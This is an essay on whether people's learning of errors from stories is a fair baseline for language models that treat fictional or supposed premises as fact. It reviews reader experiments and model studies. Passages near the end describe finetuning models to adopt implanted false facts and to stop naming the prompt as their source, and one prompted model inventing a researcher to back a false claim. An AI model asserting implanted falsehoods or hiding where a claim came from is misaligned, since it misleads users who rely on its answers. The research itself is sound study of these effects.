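# Whether human learning from fiction is a valid baseline for language models that mix up fictional and factual premises

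## The two effects and four meanings of "baseline"

People learn about the world from novels, films and short stories, and some of what they learn is false. Psychologists measure this effect by giving volunteers a story that contains factual errors and then testing their general knowledge. Language models can make a mistake that looks similar when they use a claim that a user offered as fiction, or only for the sake of argument, in an answer about the real world. One reply is that people do it too. The strength of this reply depends on how similar the two effects are and on which of four different claims the speaker means by it.

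The characters in a story might treat St Petersburg as the capital of Russia, when the capital is Moscow. For *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) had people read short stories of this general kind, which included information about the real world. As *Reducing reliance on inaccurate information* (Rapp, Hinze and colleagues, 2013) recounts, people who read a St Petersburg version give that answer on a later test more often than people who read a version without the claim. If a language model is given the same story, is asked for the capital of Russia, and answers "St Petersburg" without mentioning the story, then the reader and the model have reached the same wrong answer from the same text.

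They did so under different conditions, though. In the experiments that Rapp and colleagues ran themselves, readers finished a 19-page story and then spent seven and a half minutes on puzzles before they saw the test. The model has the whole story available while it answers.

### What a model reads and what it has learned

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text, computes how likely each possible next word (strictly, each next fragment of a word) is, and builds an answer one fragment at a time. The *weights* are the numbers inside that function. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well, and they hold the model's lasting knowledge, such as the fact that Moscow is the capital of Russia. The *context window* is the text the model can read directly while it answers: the user's question, any attached document, and the conversation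 so far.

A false claim can therefore reach a model in two ways. Prompting puts the claim into the context window but leaves the weights unchanged, so the claim is gone in a new conversation without the story. Finetuning trains a finished model on additional text and changes its weights, so the claim can appear in any later conversation, even without the story. In *synthetic document finetuning*, the additional text consists of generated documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that all treat a chosen claim as true.

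False claims affect a model differently depending on whether they come from the prompt or from finetuning. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested both methods on an open model from Meta, using false claims such as that cakes bake at 450°F. The prompted model used the claims in its work but tended to drop them when challenged, whereas the finetuned model often kept defending them. An ordinary prompted model also tends to say where it got a claim. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false facts into a labelled slot in the prompt. If the original model went along with them at all, it almost always named the prompt as its source.

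Neither experiment used fiction. The generated documents present their claim as fact, and so do the false Facebook posts about the 2019–20 Australian bushfires that *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) used to train models. A model that repeats such a claim has absorbed misinformation, but it hasn't confused fiction with fact, because nothing in the text marked it as fiction. The experiments show that training can change a model's weights so that it repeats a false claim, but they don't show how often this happens when the claim is clearly labelled as fiction.

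### What counts as premise leakage

*Premise leakage* happens when a language model treats a claim as true of the real world when its source only supposed, narrated or pretended it. *Human leakage* is the same outcome in people, who give a story's false claim as an answer about the real world or come to believe it. Remembering the claim is harmless in itself. A reader who recalls that St Petersburg was the capital in a novel has remembered correctly. But the reader also needs to remember that the claim is fictional because, as *Memory of Fictional Information* explains, remembered fact may properly update a person's beliefs and guide decisions, while remembered fiction usually shouldn't.

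Three other outcomes are easy to confuse with leakage. The St Petersburg story provides a test case for each.

| Outcome | What the model reads first | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise leakage | The St Petersburg story | What is the capital of Russia in the real world? | St Petersburg |
| Reverse intrusion | The St Petersburg story | Which city is the capital of Russia in the story? | Moscow |
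| Correct answer inside the fiction | The St Petersburg story | Which city is the capital of Russia in the story? | St Petersburg |
| Ordinary factual error | A story that never mentions Russia | What is the capital of Russia in the real world? | St Petersburg |

*Reverse intrusion* is the opposite error to leakage: real-world knowledge overrides a premise that should govern the answer. The answer "St Petersburg" is wrong in the first row and right in the third, so nobcan score it without knowing which world the question was about. If someone asks only "What is the capital of Russia?" straight after a story in which it is St Petersburg, the question could be about either world. Rapp and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by asking readers whether each statement was "true in everyday life". They also gave a second group of readers an unrelated detective story, to learn how people judge the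 same statements after a story that neither supports nor contradicts them. A test of models needs both precautions.

*Counterfactual reasoning* (Li, Yu and Ettinger, 2023) tests language models for both errors. One item begins "If cats were vegetarians, people would love them" and continues with families who would feed cats with either fish or cabbages. Cabbages is the right ending within the premise. A second version has the same opening but continues "In reality, families feed cats with", which makes fish right. Li and colleagues recorded which ending each model assigned the higher probability. On their larger set of items, GPT-3, an OpenAI model of that period, favored the cabbage-type ending 71.3% of the time within the premise. The other 28.7% were cases of reverse intrusion, in which real-world knowledge overrode the premise. After "In reality", GPT-3 still favored the cabbage-type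 ending in 28.0% of items, but perhaps half of this apparent leakage would have occurred anyway, since it favored that ending in 14.7% of items with no premise at all. This estimate is rough because the wording of the no-premise control differs slightly.

The older GPT-2 chose "cabbages" in 53.7% of items inside the premise and in 51.9% after "In reality", so the signal to leave the hypothetical world made almost no difference. Li and colleagues attribute much of this to simple word association: "vegetarians" makes "cabbages" more likely nearby, whatever the grammar. Those models date from 2022 or earlier and chose between two ready-made endings, so the percentages are weak evidence about a current chatbot. The design is still useful, and it shows why a leakage rate should be reported with a reverse intrusion rate, since a model that ignored every premise would never leak but would be useless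 for fiction.

Models make factual errors even without a fictional premise. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of 817 questions with no story attached, drew false answers from models that often echoed popular misconceptions. Some models also lack a stable answer. Khatun and Brown (2024), in *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation*, put the same statements to nine models in several wordings and found that GPT-3 agreed both when the user called a statement true and when the user called it false. A single answer of "St Petersburg" from a model like that is weak evidence of anything. The tester has to check beforehand that the model reliably answers "Moscow", then ask in several wordings, with and without the story. Fazio, Barber and colleagues (2013), in *Creating illusions of knowledge*, did a similar check with people and found that participants repeated errors from stories on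 questions they had answered correctly two weeks earlier.

"Treats as true" covers more than repeating a claim. After a text claiming that water is toxic, *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns* (2023) fails an answer if it says water is toxic, partly concedes the point, or warns that food containing water is generally not edible. An answer passes if it calls the text fictional. These rules may still miss cases, since Tian and Rizoiu found that truthful correction could restore a model's factual answer without repairing the decisions that depended on the fact. Psychologists usually test for leakage in humans with quiz questions, which may therefore understate the problem in a model.

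### Four claims in "people do it too"

A *baseline* is a human result against which someone compares a model. Its most modest use is to help readers judge how large or small the model's result is. When *TruthfulQA* appeared, the best model gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, which is hard to interpret without knowing that people managed 94%. For leakage, the equivalent would be a human rate and a model rate on the same stories and questions, each with the control rate subtracted. The human rate also has to come with a description of how it was measured. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of AI models in chemistry and biology, asks developers who cite a human baseline to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, how long they had, and how their test differed from the model's. Any story experiment will have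 a difference to report, because a model with the story in its context window can consult the text while answering, and people working from memory cannot.

A human result can also serve as a source of predictions about models. For this use, the conditions that change the effect matter far more than its size. *Learning errors from fiction* (Marsh and Fazio, 2006) found that warning students about errors in the stories did not reduce their reliance on those errors. David Rapp and his colleagues found that false claims misled readers much less in fantasy stories than in realistic ones, according to an article in The Conversation. If models respond as people do, a warning at the top of the prompt will achieve little, and a fantasy setting will lower the leakage rate. Researchers can test each prediction by varying the condition and measuring how the model's leakage rate changes. The prediction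 must also specify the task, because the effect of style can depend on it. *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* (2025) found that false text in a narrative, subjective style misled models more when the task required several steps of reasoning, while formal, objective text misled them more when they only had to match facts.

Someone who offers "people do it too" as an explanation is claiming that the same kind of process produces the error in both people and models. Matching error rates and a handful of successful predictions are not enough to support that claim. It needs evidence about the processes themselves, such as an intervention on a supposed cause that changes the error in both people and models in the way the explanation requires. *LLMorphism* (2026) calls the inference from similar language to similar cognition questionable. *You Can't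 Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) reports that linguists make a related point about sentence processing, that a match in behaviour does not by itself reveal the steps that produced it.

The last claim is that if people leak at some rate and society tolerates it, a model that leaks at the same rate is good enough. No memory experiment can establish this, because it is partly a value judgement. Evidence for it would have to concern consequences, such as who relies on the answer, whether they can check it, how much harm a mistake does and what they would have consulted otherwise. The human rate does have one legitimate use here, which is to correct inflated ideas of human competence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) discusses "anthropofabulation", Cameron Buckner's word for measuring nonhuman performance against such ideas. A critic who demands zero leakage on the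 ground that people never confuse novels with news makes this mistake. The story experiments show that people do confuse them, but not that the actual human rate is acceptable.

### How the claims come apart

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest real case, although its tasks did not test learning from fiction. The study gave 54 open-weight models text versions of 13 psychological tasks and compared the results with published human data. In one task, the participant sees a run of letters and says whether the current letter matches the one two places back. People wrongly say "match" more often to lures, which are letters that match a nearby but wrong position. The models do too, so the human result would have correctly predicted the direction of the effect. But with human performance as the yardstick, the models did much worse on ordinary letters that were neither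 targets nor lures, with a false-alarm rate of 0.328, against 0.071 for people. Hou and colleagues conclude that the common lure effect "does not establish a shared mechanism".

The effect can also be the same size in people and a model but differ in other ways. Suppose, for illustration, that the St Petersburg story raises the rate of wrong answers by 20 percentage points in both. If the model's errors disappear when the question says "in reality", but people's errors persist after a plain warning, then the human data predicted the model's behaviour badly, and the increases matched only because of the conditions the testers happened to choose.

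A shared cause also doesn't require equal rates. Two readers with the same sort of memory may mistake fictional claims for facts at very different rates if one skimmed the story and the other read it three times. Predictions could fail despite a shared cause, too, if a condition that matters for people, such as the delay before the test, has no counterpart for a model that can still read the story.

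Whether a machine's error rate is acceptable is a separate question from whether it matches the human rate or has the same cause. The host of a pub quiz might accept a human rate of error from a machine whose errors have nothing to do with human memory. A pharmacist checking a dose should accept neither the machine's rate nor the human one, and learning that both came from the same process would not help.

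The claims are not fully independent. If people and models share a cause, the human findings should predict model behavior better than chance. A long run of correct predictions, especially surprising ones such as the failure of warnings, would in turn be some evidence for a shared cause.

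## How much people take from fiction

Most measurements of human leakage use an experimental design that the psychologist Elizabeth Marsh and her colleagues developed, in which people read a story containing errors and then take a quiz. In *Credible narrators and misinformed readers*, Houghton, Poirier and Klin (2022) found that undergraduates gave the story's wrong answer to 36.5% of the questions when they had read the error, and to 4.6% when the story had left the fact out. The gap of about 32 percentage points is a reasonable first estimate of human leakage, though it varies a good deal with the story, the narrator and the kind of test.

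### The standard experiment

The experimenters start from general knowledge questions that earlier students have answered, so they know roughly how hard each one is. They then write each fact into a story in three versions. In one story that Houghton and colleagues used, a man talks about a voyage he hopes to make. In the accurate version, he wants to cross the Pacific, the world's largest ocean. In the misleading version, he wants to cross "the Atlantic, the world's largest ocean". In the neutral version, he wants to cross the world's largest ocean but doesn't name it.

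In the first of the three experiments by Houghton and colleagues, 72 undergraduates read two stories, each with 12 facts: four accurate, four misleading and four neutral. Each reader saw only one version of each fact, but the experimenters rotated the versions so that every fact appeared equally often in each form across the group. They could then compare answers to the same question from people who had read the error and people who hadn't.

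After each story, readers spent five minutes on a filler task, such as putting the digits of a number in order, and then took a quiz. The filler task pushed the story out of *working memory*, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once, so any answer from the story had to come from longer-term memory. Across the two stories, readers were asked 24 questions about facts in the stories and 28 unrelated questions, which helped hide the connection between the stories and the quiz. They were told not to guess and to leave a question blank if they didn't know the answer.

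The experimenters count how often readers give the specific wrong answer that appears in the misleading version of the story. They then subtract the rate after the neutral version from the rate after the misleading version to find how much of it comes from reading the error. The leakage score for language models has the same form.

### Obscure facts, familiar facts and repeated reading

Marsh and colleagues ran three experiments of this kind for *Learning Facts From Fiction*. The stories changed readers' answers to both obscure and better-known questions, and readers picked up correct facts as well as errors. Reading the stories more than once strengthened the effect.

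Teachers use novels and films in class to teach the correct facts they contain. *Using Fictional Sources in the Classroom* (Marsh, Butler and Umanath, 2012) covers both this benefit and the risk that students also learn the errors. A reader who learned nothing from fiction would avoid these errors but would also miss many true facts.

Houghton and colleagues took their 24 facts from the experiments by Marsh and colleagues. Their results show both sides of the effect.

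| Version of the fact in the story | Story's false answer | Correct answer | Blank, or some other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3.5% | 51.4% | 45.1% |
| Neutral | 4.6% | 30.6% | 64.8% |
| Misleading | 36.5% | 21.2% | 42.3% |

The last column is 100% minus the first two. Compared with the neutral version, the misleading version raised the false answer by 31.9 points but lowered the correct answer by only 9.4. The other 22.5 points came from questions that readers would otherwise have left blank or got wrong in a different way. So most of the effect in this experiment was people filling a gap in their knowledge with something from a story.

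The 32 points are a problematic yardstick for a language model because these undergraduates didn't know most of the answers to begin with. The worrying case is a model that has learned that Moscow is the capital of Russia but still outputs "St Petersburg". Errors that override knowledge might occur at quite different rates from errors that fill a gap in it.

### Errors that contradict what readers know

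Fazio and colleagues quizzed people two weeks before giving them the stories, so they could look separately at the questions each person had got right. One false claim in the stories was that Franklin invented the light bulb, which most people know to be Edison's invention.

The stories raised the rate of false answers by the same amount whether or not participants had already known the facts. Participants even repeated errors from the stories on questions they had earlier answered correctly with the highest level of confidence.

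If errors in a story override known answers as readily as they fill gaps, a misleading story should replace about 32% of the correct answers that readers would otherwise have given. Houghton and colleagues found that readers gave 30.6% correct answers after the neutral version, so the expected fall is 32% of that, or 9.8 points. The actual fall was 9.4 points. This is only a rough check, because they didn't test what each reader knew beforehand, but it supports using the same figure for facts that people know.

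The participants had not necessarily forgotten about Edison, because someone can have two answers stored in memory and produce the one that comes to mind first. The finding also may not extend to every falsehood. The errors in these experiments are mostly plausible ones, in which a character names the wrong ocean or the wrong inventor. "Narcolepsy", for example, is a plausible wrong name for the inability to sleep because it is also a sleep disorder. Hinze and colleagues (2014), as Houghton and colleagues recount, found that readers relied more on plausible errors than on implausible ones, so there is no reason to expect a third of readers to repeat an absurd answer.

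### Errors that the story never stated

Readers also infer things that a story never states. Suppose a character says that St Petersburg is the capital of Russia, and many pages later another character says that the Kremlin is in the Russian capital. A reader who puts the two together will conclude that the Kremlin is in St Petersburg.

Butler, Dennis and Marsh (2012), in *Inferring facts from fiction*, tested whether people retain conclusions they deduce from a story. The stories contained correct, neutral and misleading references to facts. Readers could combine each reference with a later one to deduce a conclusion, which the quiz asked about. Readers drew these conclusions and still held them when they took the quiz, whether or not the conclusions were true in the real world. It made no difference whether the two references were in consecutive sentences or many sentences apart.

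A quiz that asks only about the errors printed in a story will therefore miss some of what people took from it. The result also rules out the simplest explanation of human leakage, that readers just repeat a phrase they saw a few minutes earlier, because these readers had combined the false reference with other information and remembered what they inferred. A human baseline for a model's false inferences has to come from questions about inferences, because people may pick up stated errors at a different rate.

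### Who tells the story

Houghton and colleagues tested whether readers take fewer errors from a narrator who seems unreliable. In their first experiment, each person read one story with a reliable narrator and one with an unreliable narrator. In a story about medical school, the reliable narrator remembers every detail and studied hard, while the unreliable one has tried to forget the whole thing and "barely paid attention in high school". Both versions of the story contained the same facts and errors.

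Readers repeated 40.6% of the reliable narrators' errors and 32.3% of the unreliable narrators' errors, or about 1.6 and 1.3 of the four errors in each story. This modest difference came mostly from the medical story, where it was 13.9 points, compared with 2.8 points in the story about an ocean voyage. Houghton and colleagues suspect that they had manipulated two different traits. The bad medical student lacked expertise, whereas the unreliable voyager came across mainly as odd.

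The second experiment used a new story and concentrated on expertise. Fifty-two undergraduates each read one version, after a full-page introduction that encouraged them to think about the narrator, Wanda, as a storyteller. It described her either as knowing her subject and having an excellent memory, or as absent-minded and tending to leave out or invent details. Readers repeated 53.4% of the errors from the credible Wanda and 39.4% of those from the non-credible one. There was no neutral version this time, but readers gave the false answers only about 2% of the time after the accurate version.

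In all three experiments, the narrator's credibility had no effect on how well readers learned the accurate facts. Distrust seems to have reduced only the learning of errors. Perhaps readers who doubted Wanda checked her claims against what they already knew and accepted the true ones.

The narrator's effect turned up three times, which makes it consistent enough to take seriously, but most of the leakage remained even with the worst narrators. In the first experiment, errors from unreliable narrators raised false answers by 27.4 points over the neutral version, compared with 36.4 points for errors from reliable narrators. A single human rate hides this difference, so the higher figure is the better baseline for a model when a confident expert tells the story, and the lower one is better when the narrator is scatterbrained.

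### Studies that measure agreement

In a quiz, people have to produce an answer. In other experiments, they read a story and then judge whether a statement is true, or say how much they agree with it. These statements are often broader claims about how the world works, such as that seat belts save lives.

Prentice, Gerrig and Bailis ran an early and influential experiment of this kind in 1997. According to Houghton and colleagues, people accepted false claims after reading them in a fictional narrative, for example that mental illness is contagious or that aerobic exercise weakens the heart and lungs. Wheeler, Green and Brock repeated the experiment in 1999, with mixed results. Rapp and colleagues still count both papers as evidence that false claims in stories affect judgments of truth.

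Rapp and colleagues then used an adapted version of the 1997 story, "The Kidnapping", in their own experiments. To check whether people knew which claims were true, they first showed 28 students the true and false forms of 16 claims side by side and asked them to pick the more accurate form. On average, 82% picked the form that the experimenters considered true, but for one claim only 21% did. Readers who agree with the "false" form of a claim like that may have believed it before they read the story. Rapp and colleagues replaced the three weakest claims, and average agreement in a second group rose to 92%.

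Prentice and colleagues hadn't tested their claims in this way, so some of the apparent persuasion in their earlier experiment could have been opinion that readers already held. But the effect still appeared with the improved claims. In the new experiment, 28 undergraduates made twice as many wrong judgments about claims they had read in false form as about claims they had read in true form.

The "twice as many" figure is not directly comparable with the quiz results. It is relative to readers who had just seen the accurate version, which may have helped them. Readers of "The Kidnapping" also had much more contact with each falsehood, because the characters discussed each claim for one to six short paragraphs, while a misleading reference in a quiz experiment may take up half a sentence.

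The third experiment by Houghton and colleagues links the two traditions more closely, because it kept the Wanda story but replaced the open quiz with true-or-false judgments. The 105 participants read the story on a screen one line at a time, so that they couldn't reread it. They then judged statements such as "The world's largest ocean is the Atlantic" as quickly as they could. They accepted 70.9% of the errors from the credible Wanda and 57.6% of those from the non-credible one, an average of 64.3%.

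Those rates are much higher than the quiz results, but so is the control rate. The same participants accepted 41.9% of false statements that hadn't appeared in the story. The increase due to the story is therefore about 22 points, smaller than in the open quiz. This figure is also uncertain, because the false statements outside the story concerned different facts, which may have been easier or harder to reject. The first experiment had a much better control because it used rotated versions.

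### What happens after a delay

All the percentages so far come from tests given within minutes of reading. Psychologists have also tested people days or weeks later, and the results depend on what they measured.

Appel and Richter (2007) measured agreement with claims from a fictional narrative. According to Houghton and colleagues, the study found that the false claims had become more persuasive after two weeks, whereas ordinary forgetting would have made them less so. A possible explanation is that readers forget where they got a claim faster than they forget the claim itself.

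Marsh and colleagues tested participants with quiz questions after a week. The stories most strongly affected answers to questions that participants had also answered in the first session. Someone who writes "St Petersburg" on the first quiz has both read and produced the error, which probably makes it easier to produce again, so the delayed results of people who took both quizzes partly measure the effect of the first quiz.

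In *Fact learning*, participants read stories with correct and misleading information, then took a quiz and said whether they remembered each answer, just knew it or found it familiar. Over two days, answers from the stories shifted from "remembered" towards "just known", though repeated testing slowed the shift. An error from a story can thus come to feel like general knowledge within days, which fits the growth in persuasion that Appel and Richter reported.

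Over two weeks, a reader's agreement with a story's false claims can grow while their ability to produce those claims on an open quiz fades. The reader would then look more misled on one test and less misled on the other, so these findings don't yield a single correction for delay.

### Repeating an answer and believing it

A participant who writes "St Petersburg" as the capital of Russia gets the same score whatever her reason. She may believe it. She may have no idea and write the only Russian city that comes to mind, despite the instruction not to guess. Or she may suspect that the quiz is about the story and give the answer she thinks the experimenters want. Houghton and colleagues concede that some of their participants may have noticed the connection between the story and the quiz.

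Their own data suggest that readers can repeat a narrator's errors without trusting her. Readers of the non-credible Wanda rated their trust in her at 3.27 on a scale from 1 to 7, but still repeated 39.4% of her errors. They rated the narrator as a whole, so the ratings don't show what they thought of any particular claim. But given how little they trusted her, it would be odd to say that they had all adopted her opinions.

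In the same experiment, people who had read an error gave the correct answer 25.1% of the time if the error came from the non-credible Wanda and 13.2% if it came from the credible one. Both groups had read the same errors and presumably knew about the same amount beforehand, so some readers of the credible Wanda must have had the right answer in memory without using it. That, too, looks more like the error crowding out the right answer than like a lasting change of mind. The first experiment showed no such difference in correct answers, though, so the evidence is limited.

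People can also accept a claim that they would never have produced. A reader may not recall which ocean the man wanted to cross and leave the quiz question blank, but then agree with a sentence that says the Atlantic is the largest ocean. A true-or-false test can detect this error, which an open quiz misses, but its results also include lucky and unlucky guesses, as the 41.9% for unread falsehoods shows.

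People probably make such judgments largely by intuition. *More than true or false* describes a proposal by Brashier and Marsh that people judge a statement's truth partly by how often statements are true in general, partly by how easy the statement is to process, and partly by whether it matches what is in memory. Someone who read about the Atlantic in a sea story a few minutes earlier will find a statement that repeats what she read easy to process and consistent with her memory. She can then call it true without deciding that the story's author is an authority on oceans.

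Confidence ratings measure belief more directly than quiz answers alone. Salovich, Donovan and colleagues (2020) had participants read either a long story containing accurate and inaccurate claims or a control story without them, then make judgments and rate their confidence in each. According to Houghton and colleagues' summary, readers were generally more confident about claims they had seen in the story, whether or not the claims were accurate. People who were only guessing or humoring the experimenter would have little reason to become more confident, so at least some human leakage goes beyond repetition. It is unclear how much does, so a quiz score should be treated as a rate of false answers, not a rate of false beliefs.

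### A range for comparison

The table lists the results that can be used for comparison. Each difference is the rate after a false claim minus the control rate, in percentage points.

| Experiment | Test | After the false claim | Control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houghton and colleagues, experiment 1, reliable narrator | Open quiz | 40.6% | 4.2%, neutral version | 36.4 |
| The same, unreliable narrator | Open quiz | 32.3% | 4.9%, neutral version | 27.4 |
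| Experiment 2, credible narrator | Open quiz | 53.4% | 2.1%, accurate version | 51.3 |
| The same, non-credible narrator | Open quiz | 39.4% | 2.2%, accurate version | 37.2 |
| Experiment 3, both narrators | True or false | 64.3% | 41.9%, other false statements | 22.4 |
| Rapp and colleagues | True or false | Twice as many errors | Accurate version | Not on this scale |

For an open quiz, a fair comparison should start from the first experiment's 27 to 36 points, because only that experiment had both a neutral version and rotated facts. The second experiment shows that the figure can go above 50 with a different story and a vivid, expert narrator. It had no neutral version, but this probably matters little, since accurate and neutral versions produced almost equally few false answers in the first experiment. For true-or-false judgments, 22 points is only a rough guide. A tester who asks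 a model open questions should compare its results with people's results on the open quiz, since people look much more gullible on a true-or-false test until the tester subtracts the control.

The range applies to American undergraduates tested about five minutes after reading plausible errors in stories with realistic settings. Children can differ from adults and from one another. Fazio and Marsh (2008) found that older children picked up more false facts from stories than younger ones did, because they were better at forming memories of the misinformation. A low rate of human leakage can therefore reflect poor memory, and the baseline depends on the age group tested.

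The basic effect is well established. Houghton and colleagues list a dozen earlier papers that found it, and they found it again in three experiments of their own. Most of the earlier papers came from two research groups, around Marsh at Duke University and David Rapp at Northwestern University, and they often share stories and questions. The repeated findings are good evidence that these materials produce the effect in students, but weaker evidence about what happens when somebody reads a novel for pleasure over a month.

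These experiments also don't isolate the contribution of fiction. The misleading, neutral and accurate versions are all fiction, so the difference between them measures the effect of reading an error in a story. People might pick up just as many errors from a newspaper. *Learning misinformation from fictional sources* gives reasons to expect a difference in either direction. A reader absorbed in a story may have less access to what she knows and so miss the errors, but she may also attend to the plot and fail to store incidental details, including errors. Strange and Leung (1999), cited by Houghton and colleagues, found that a narrative was equally persuasive whether it was labeled fiction or news. If that holds for factual errors too, the 27 to 36 points reflect how people learn from stories in general, and labeling a story as fiction does little to protect them.

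## What language models do with false premises

Readers in the story experiments repeated about a third of the errors they read. Language models vary far more than that. In a 2023 test that gave several models paragraphs contradicting familiar facts, the share of answers that followed the paragraph ranged from 1% for one model to 90% for another. When a model is trained on a false claim, whether it absorbs the claim depends heavily on how plausible the claim is. Labeling the training documents as false often does little to prevent the model from absorbing it.

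### Stepping into a hypothetical and out again

In 2022, Li and colleagues ran their test about vegetarian cats on two sets of items, a larger one they generated automatically and a smaller, hand-written one from a reading experiment with people. GPT-3's apparent leakage rate after "In reality" was 28.0% on the generated items and 56.2% on the hand-written ones. Subtracting the rates measured without a premise leaves about 13 and 37.5 percentage points, respectively.

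The larger figure is close to the human range of 27 to 36 points, but only by coincidence. GPT-3 was tested on two given endings a few words after the premise, whereas the students had to produce an answer five minutes after finishing a story. Li and colleagues suspect that their two sets of items gave different results because the generated items have more text between "vegetarians" and the ending, which would weaken a simple association between the words.

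Another of their experiments replaced the cats with unspecified pets, so that knowing what cats eat didn't help. One version opens with "If the pets were vegetarians" and then describes what people in fact feed them, ending with either fish or cabbages. The "if" and "were" imply that the pets aren't vegetarians, which makes fish the better ending. A second version opens with "Because the pets are vegetarians", which makes cabbages better. On the larger set, GPT-3 favored fish in 47.6% of items after "if" and 32.2% after "because", so the grammar had some effect. But with no opening sentence, it favored fish in 73.8%. A sentence implying that the pets weren't vegetarians had therefore lowered the preference for fish by 26 points, apparently because it contained the word "vegetarians". BERT, an older Google model, favored fish in 53.0% of items after either opening.

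This is a very simple kind of premise leakage. A program that tracked only which words tend to appear together would make the same mistake, even though it would have no representation of two worlds to confuse.

In the first version of the paper, Li and colleagues noticed that the models that most strongly preferred the factual ending also moved further towards the counterfactual one when the premise called for it. They suggest this happens because well-known facts appear more often in training text, including inside "if" sentences that contradict them. If the pattern still holds, a model that reliably predicts that cats eat meat should be better at writing about vegetarian cats. The test needs repeating because, apart from GPT-3, it used the smallest versions of models that are now obsolete.

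### Paragraphs that contradict a known fact

*A Glitch in the Matrix?* (Monea, Peyrard and colleagues, 2023) tested newer models on whole paragraphs. Its dataset, *Fakepedia*, starts from simple facts that an older model, GPT2-XL, could complete correctly, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. For each fact, a language model wrote a paragraph implying a false alternative, for example that the tower is in Rome. The model under test then chose between Rome and Paris, with or without an instruction to rely only on the text.

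The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the paragraph's answer. Guessing would score 50%. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of weights.

| Model | Told to rely only on the text | No such instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 92% | 90% |
| Llama 2 7B | 22% | 1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 84% | 70% |
| Llama 2 70B | 90% | 73% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | 61% | 47% |
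| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 | 50% | 27% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | 1% |

Monea and colleagues always count the paragraph's answer as correct, because they had in mind systems that look up recent documents and should trust them. This rule is fair when the model is instructed to use only the text. Answering "Paris" is then reverse intrusion, which GPT-4 Turbo may have done in up to 72% of cases.

Without the instruction, the question could be about the real world or the one described in the paragraph. If the user wants to know where the real tower stands, GPT-4 Turbo resisted leakage almost perfectly and Mistral leaked nearly every time. But Mistral did well and GPT-4 Turbo failed if the user is asking what the paragraph claims. Anyone who cites these percentages as evidence that models "confuse fiction with fact" therefore has to say which question the model was answering.

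The human experiments have no counterpart to the reverse intrusion rate. Participants had to name the world's largest ocean, but not the ocean that the man in the story wanted to cross. A reader who never absorbed the story would therefore have seemed resistant to its errors, much as GPT-4 Turbo does in the last column.

Monea and colleagues also built a harder set, in which the paragraph supports the false answer only through an intermediate false claim. The closest human result is from Butler and colleagues, who found that readers retain conclusions they have deduced from a story. Most of the models followed the text less often on this set. Mistral fell from 92% to 60% with the instruction, and the November version of GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 50% to 10%, but GPT-4 Turbo rose from 28% to 50%. GPT-4 Turbo may have been guessing, or, as Monea and colleagues also suggest, it may have been less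 critical of a claim it had to infer. Fiction often leaves false claims for the reader to infer, so the second possibility is worth testing on current models.

Monea and colleagues then measured which parts of the computation contributed to each answer in two older models, Llama 2 7B and GPT2-XL. From these measurements alone, they could predict with 92.8% accuracy whether an answer came from the paragraph. In those models, at least, the computation differed measurably between following a text and recalling a fact, even though you couldn't tell which had happened from the answer alone.

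All these models date from 2023, and the rates changed sharply within that year. GPT-3.5 Turbo followed the uninstructed paragraph 47% of the time in its March version and 24% in its June version. A company can evidently change this behavior from one release to the next, so the table can't be used to predict how a chatbot released in 2026 will behave. The prompts also didn't present the paragraphs as fiction.

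### False facts that the prompt presents as true

A model that must choose between two options cannot object to the question or point out that its answer relies on a doubtful source, but it can do both in an open-ended test.

Slocum and colleagues tested how far a prompt alone could get Llama 3.3 70B to treat false facts as true. For each false fact, they had another model write 20 system prompts, as convincing as possible, and kept the one that worked best. (A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer places ahead of the conversation.) The prompted model then used most of the false facts in practical work. One false fact was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices linked to the Fibonacci sequence. When a user asked for help with a trading algorithm, the prompted model recommended studying the 2018 research of "Dr. Elena Marconi", a researcher invented for the description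 of that false fact.

The model went along with the false claim much less when Slocum and colleagues told it to answer from common sense and first principles. A plainer prompt, which told the model to pretend a false claim was true, had a similar result. The model kept up the pretence on simple questions but did so poorly when it also had to scrutinize its reasoning. This is appropriate, since a model should keep up a pretence while the user wants it and drop it when the user asks for the truth. High scores under such prompts measure obedience, and they would count as premise leakage only if the claim turned up after the user had ended the pretence.

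Sutradhar and Roger used less persuasion. They put a single false sentence in the system prompt between two markers labeled "facts" and asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, questions that depended on it. In one check with 80 false facts, the unmodified model went along with the fact in 30% of its answers, and did so without naming the prompt as its source in only 8%. When they contradicted the model twice, the second time claiming to have looked up authoritative references, it still asserted the false fact at the end of 0.6% of the conversations.

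The 8% is the more relevant figure for leakage because an answer that begins "according to the facts provided" lets the user discount it. This source tracking also matters a good deal for the comparison with people. But the 8% has no human counterpart, because the quizzes did not measure whether a student who wrote "Atlantic" would have added "according to the story" given room on the answer sheet.

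Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs that the model represented the fact as false. They used a *Jacobian lens*, which translates the numbers in a model's middle layers into related words, and counted words such as "wrong" and "false" among the top ten. Just after the model read the fact, the average count was 0.534 for false facts and 0.007 for true ones. So the unmodified model distinguished the two, including in a setup where it often went along with the false ones.

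Slocum and colleagues got a different result with Llama. They used a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that learns to separate true statements from false ones using the numbers inside the model. It classified most of the prompted false claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. The prompts may explain the difference, since one team used a bare sentence and the other a carefully written case, but the models and measuring methods also differed. Neither method measures belief directly, so either one alone is weak evidence.

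### Training a model to stop naming the prompt

The unmodified model's tendency to name its source was easy to weaken. Sutradhar and Roger generated documents about thousands of false facts that presented each one as true, and put the relevant fact between the markers at the top of each document. They finetuned Qwen3-8B on these documents, along with ordinary questions and answers to preserve its general behavior. They then tested it with facts that were not in its training data.

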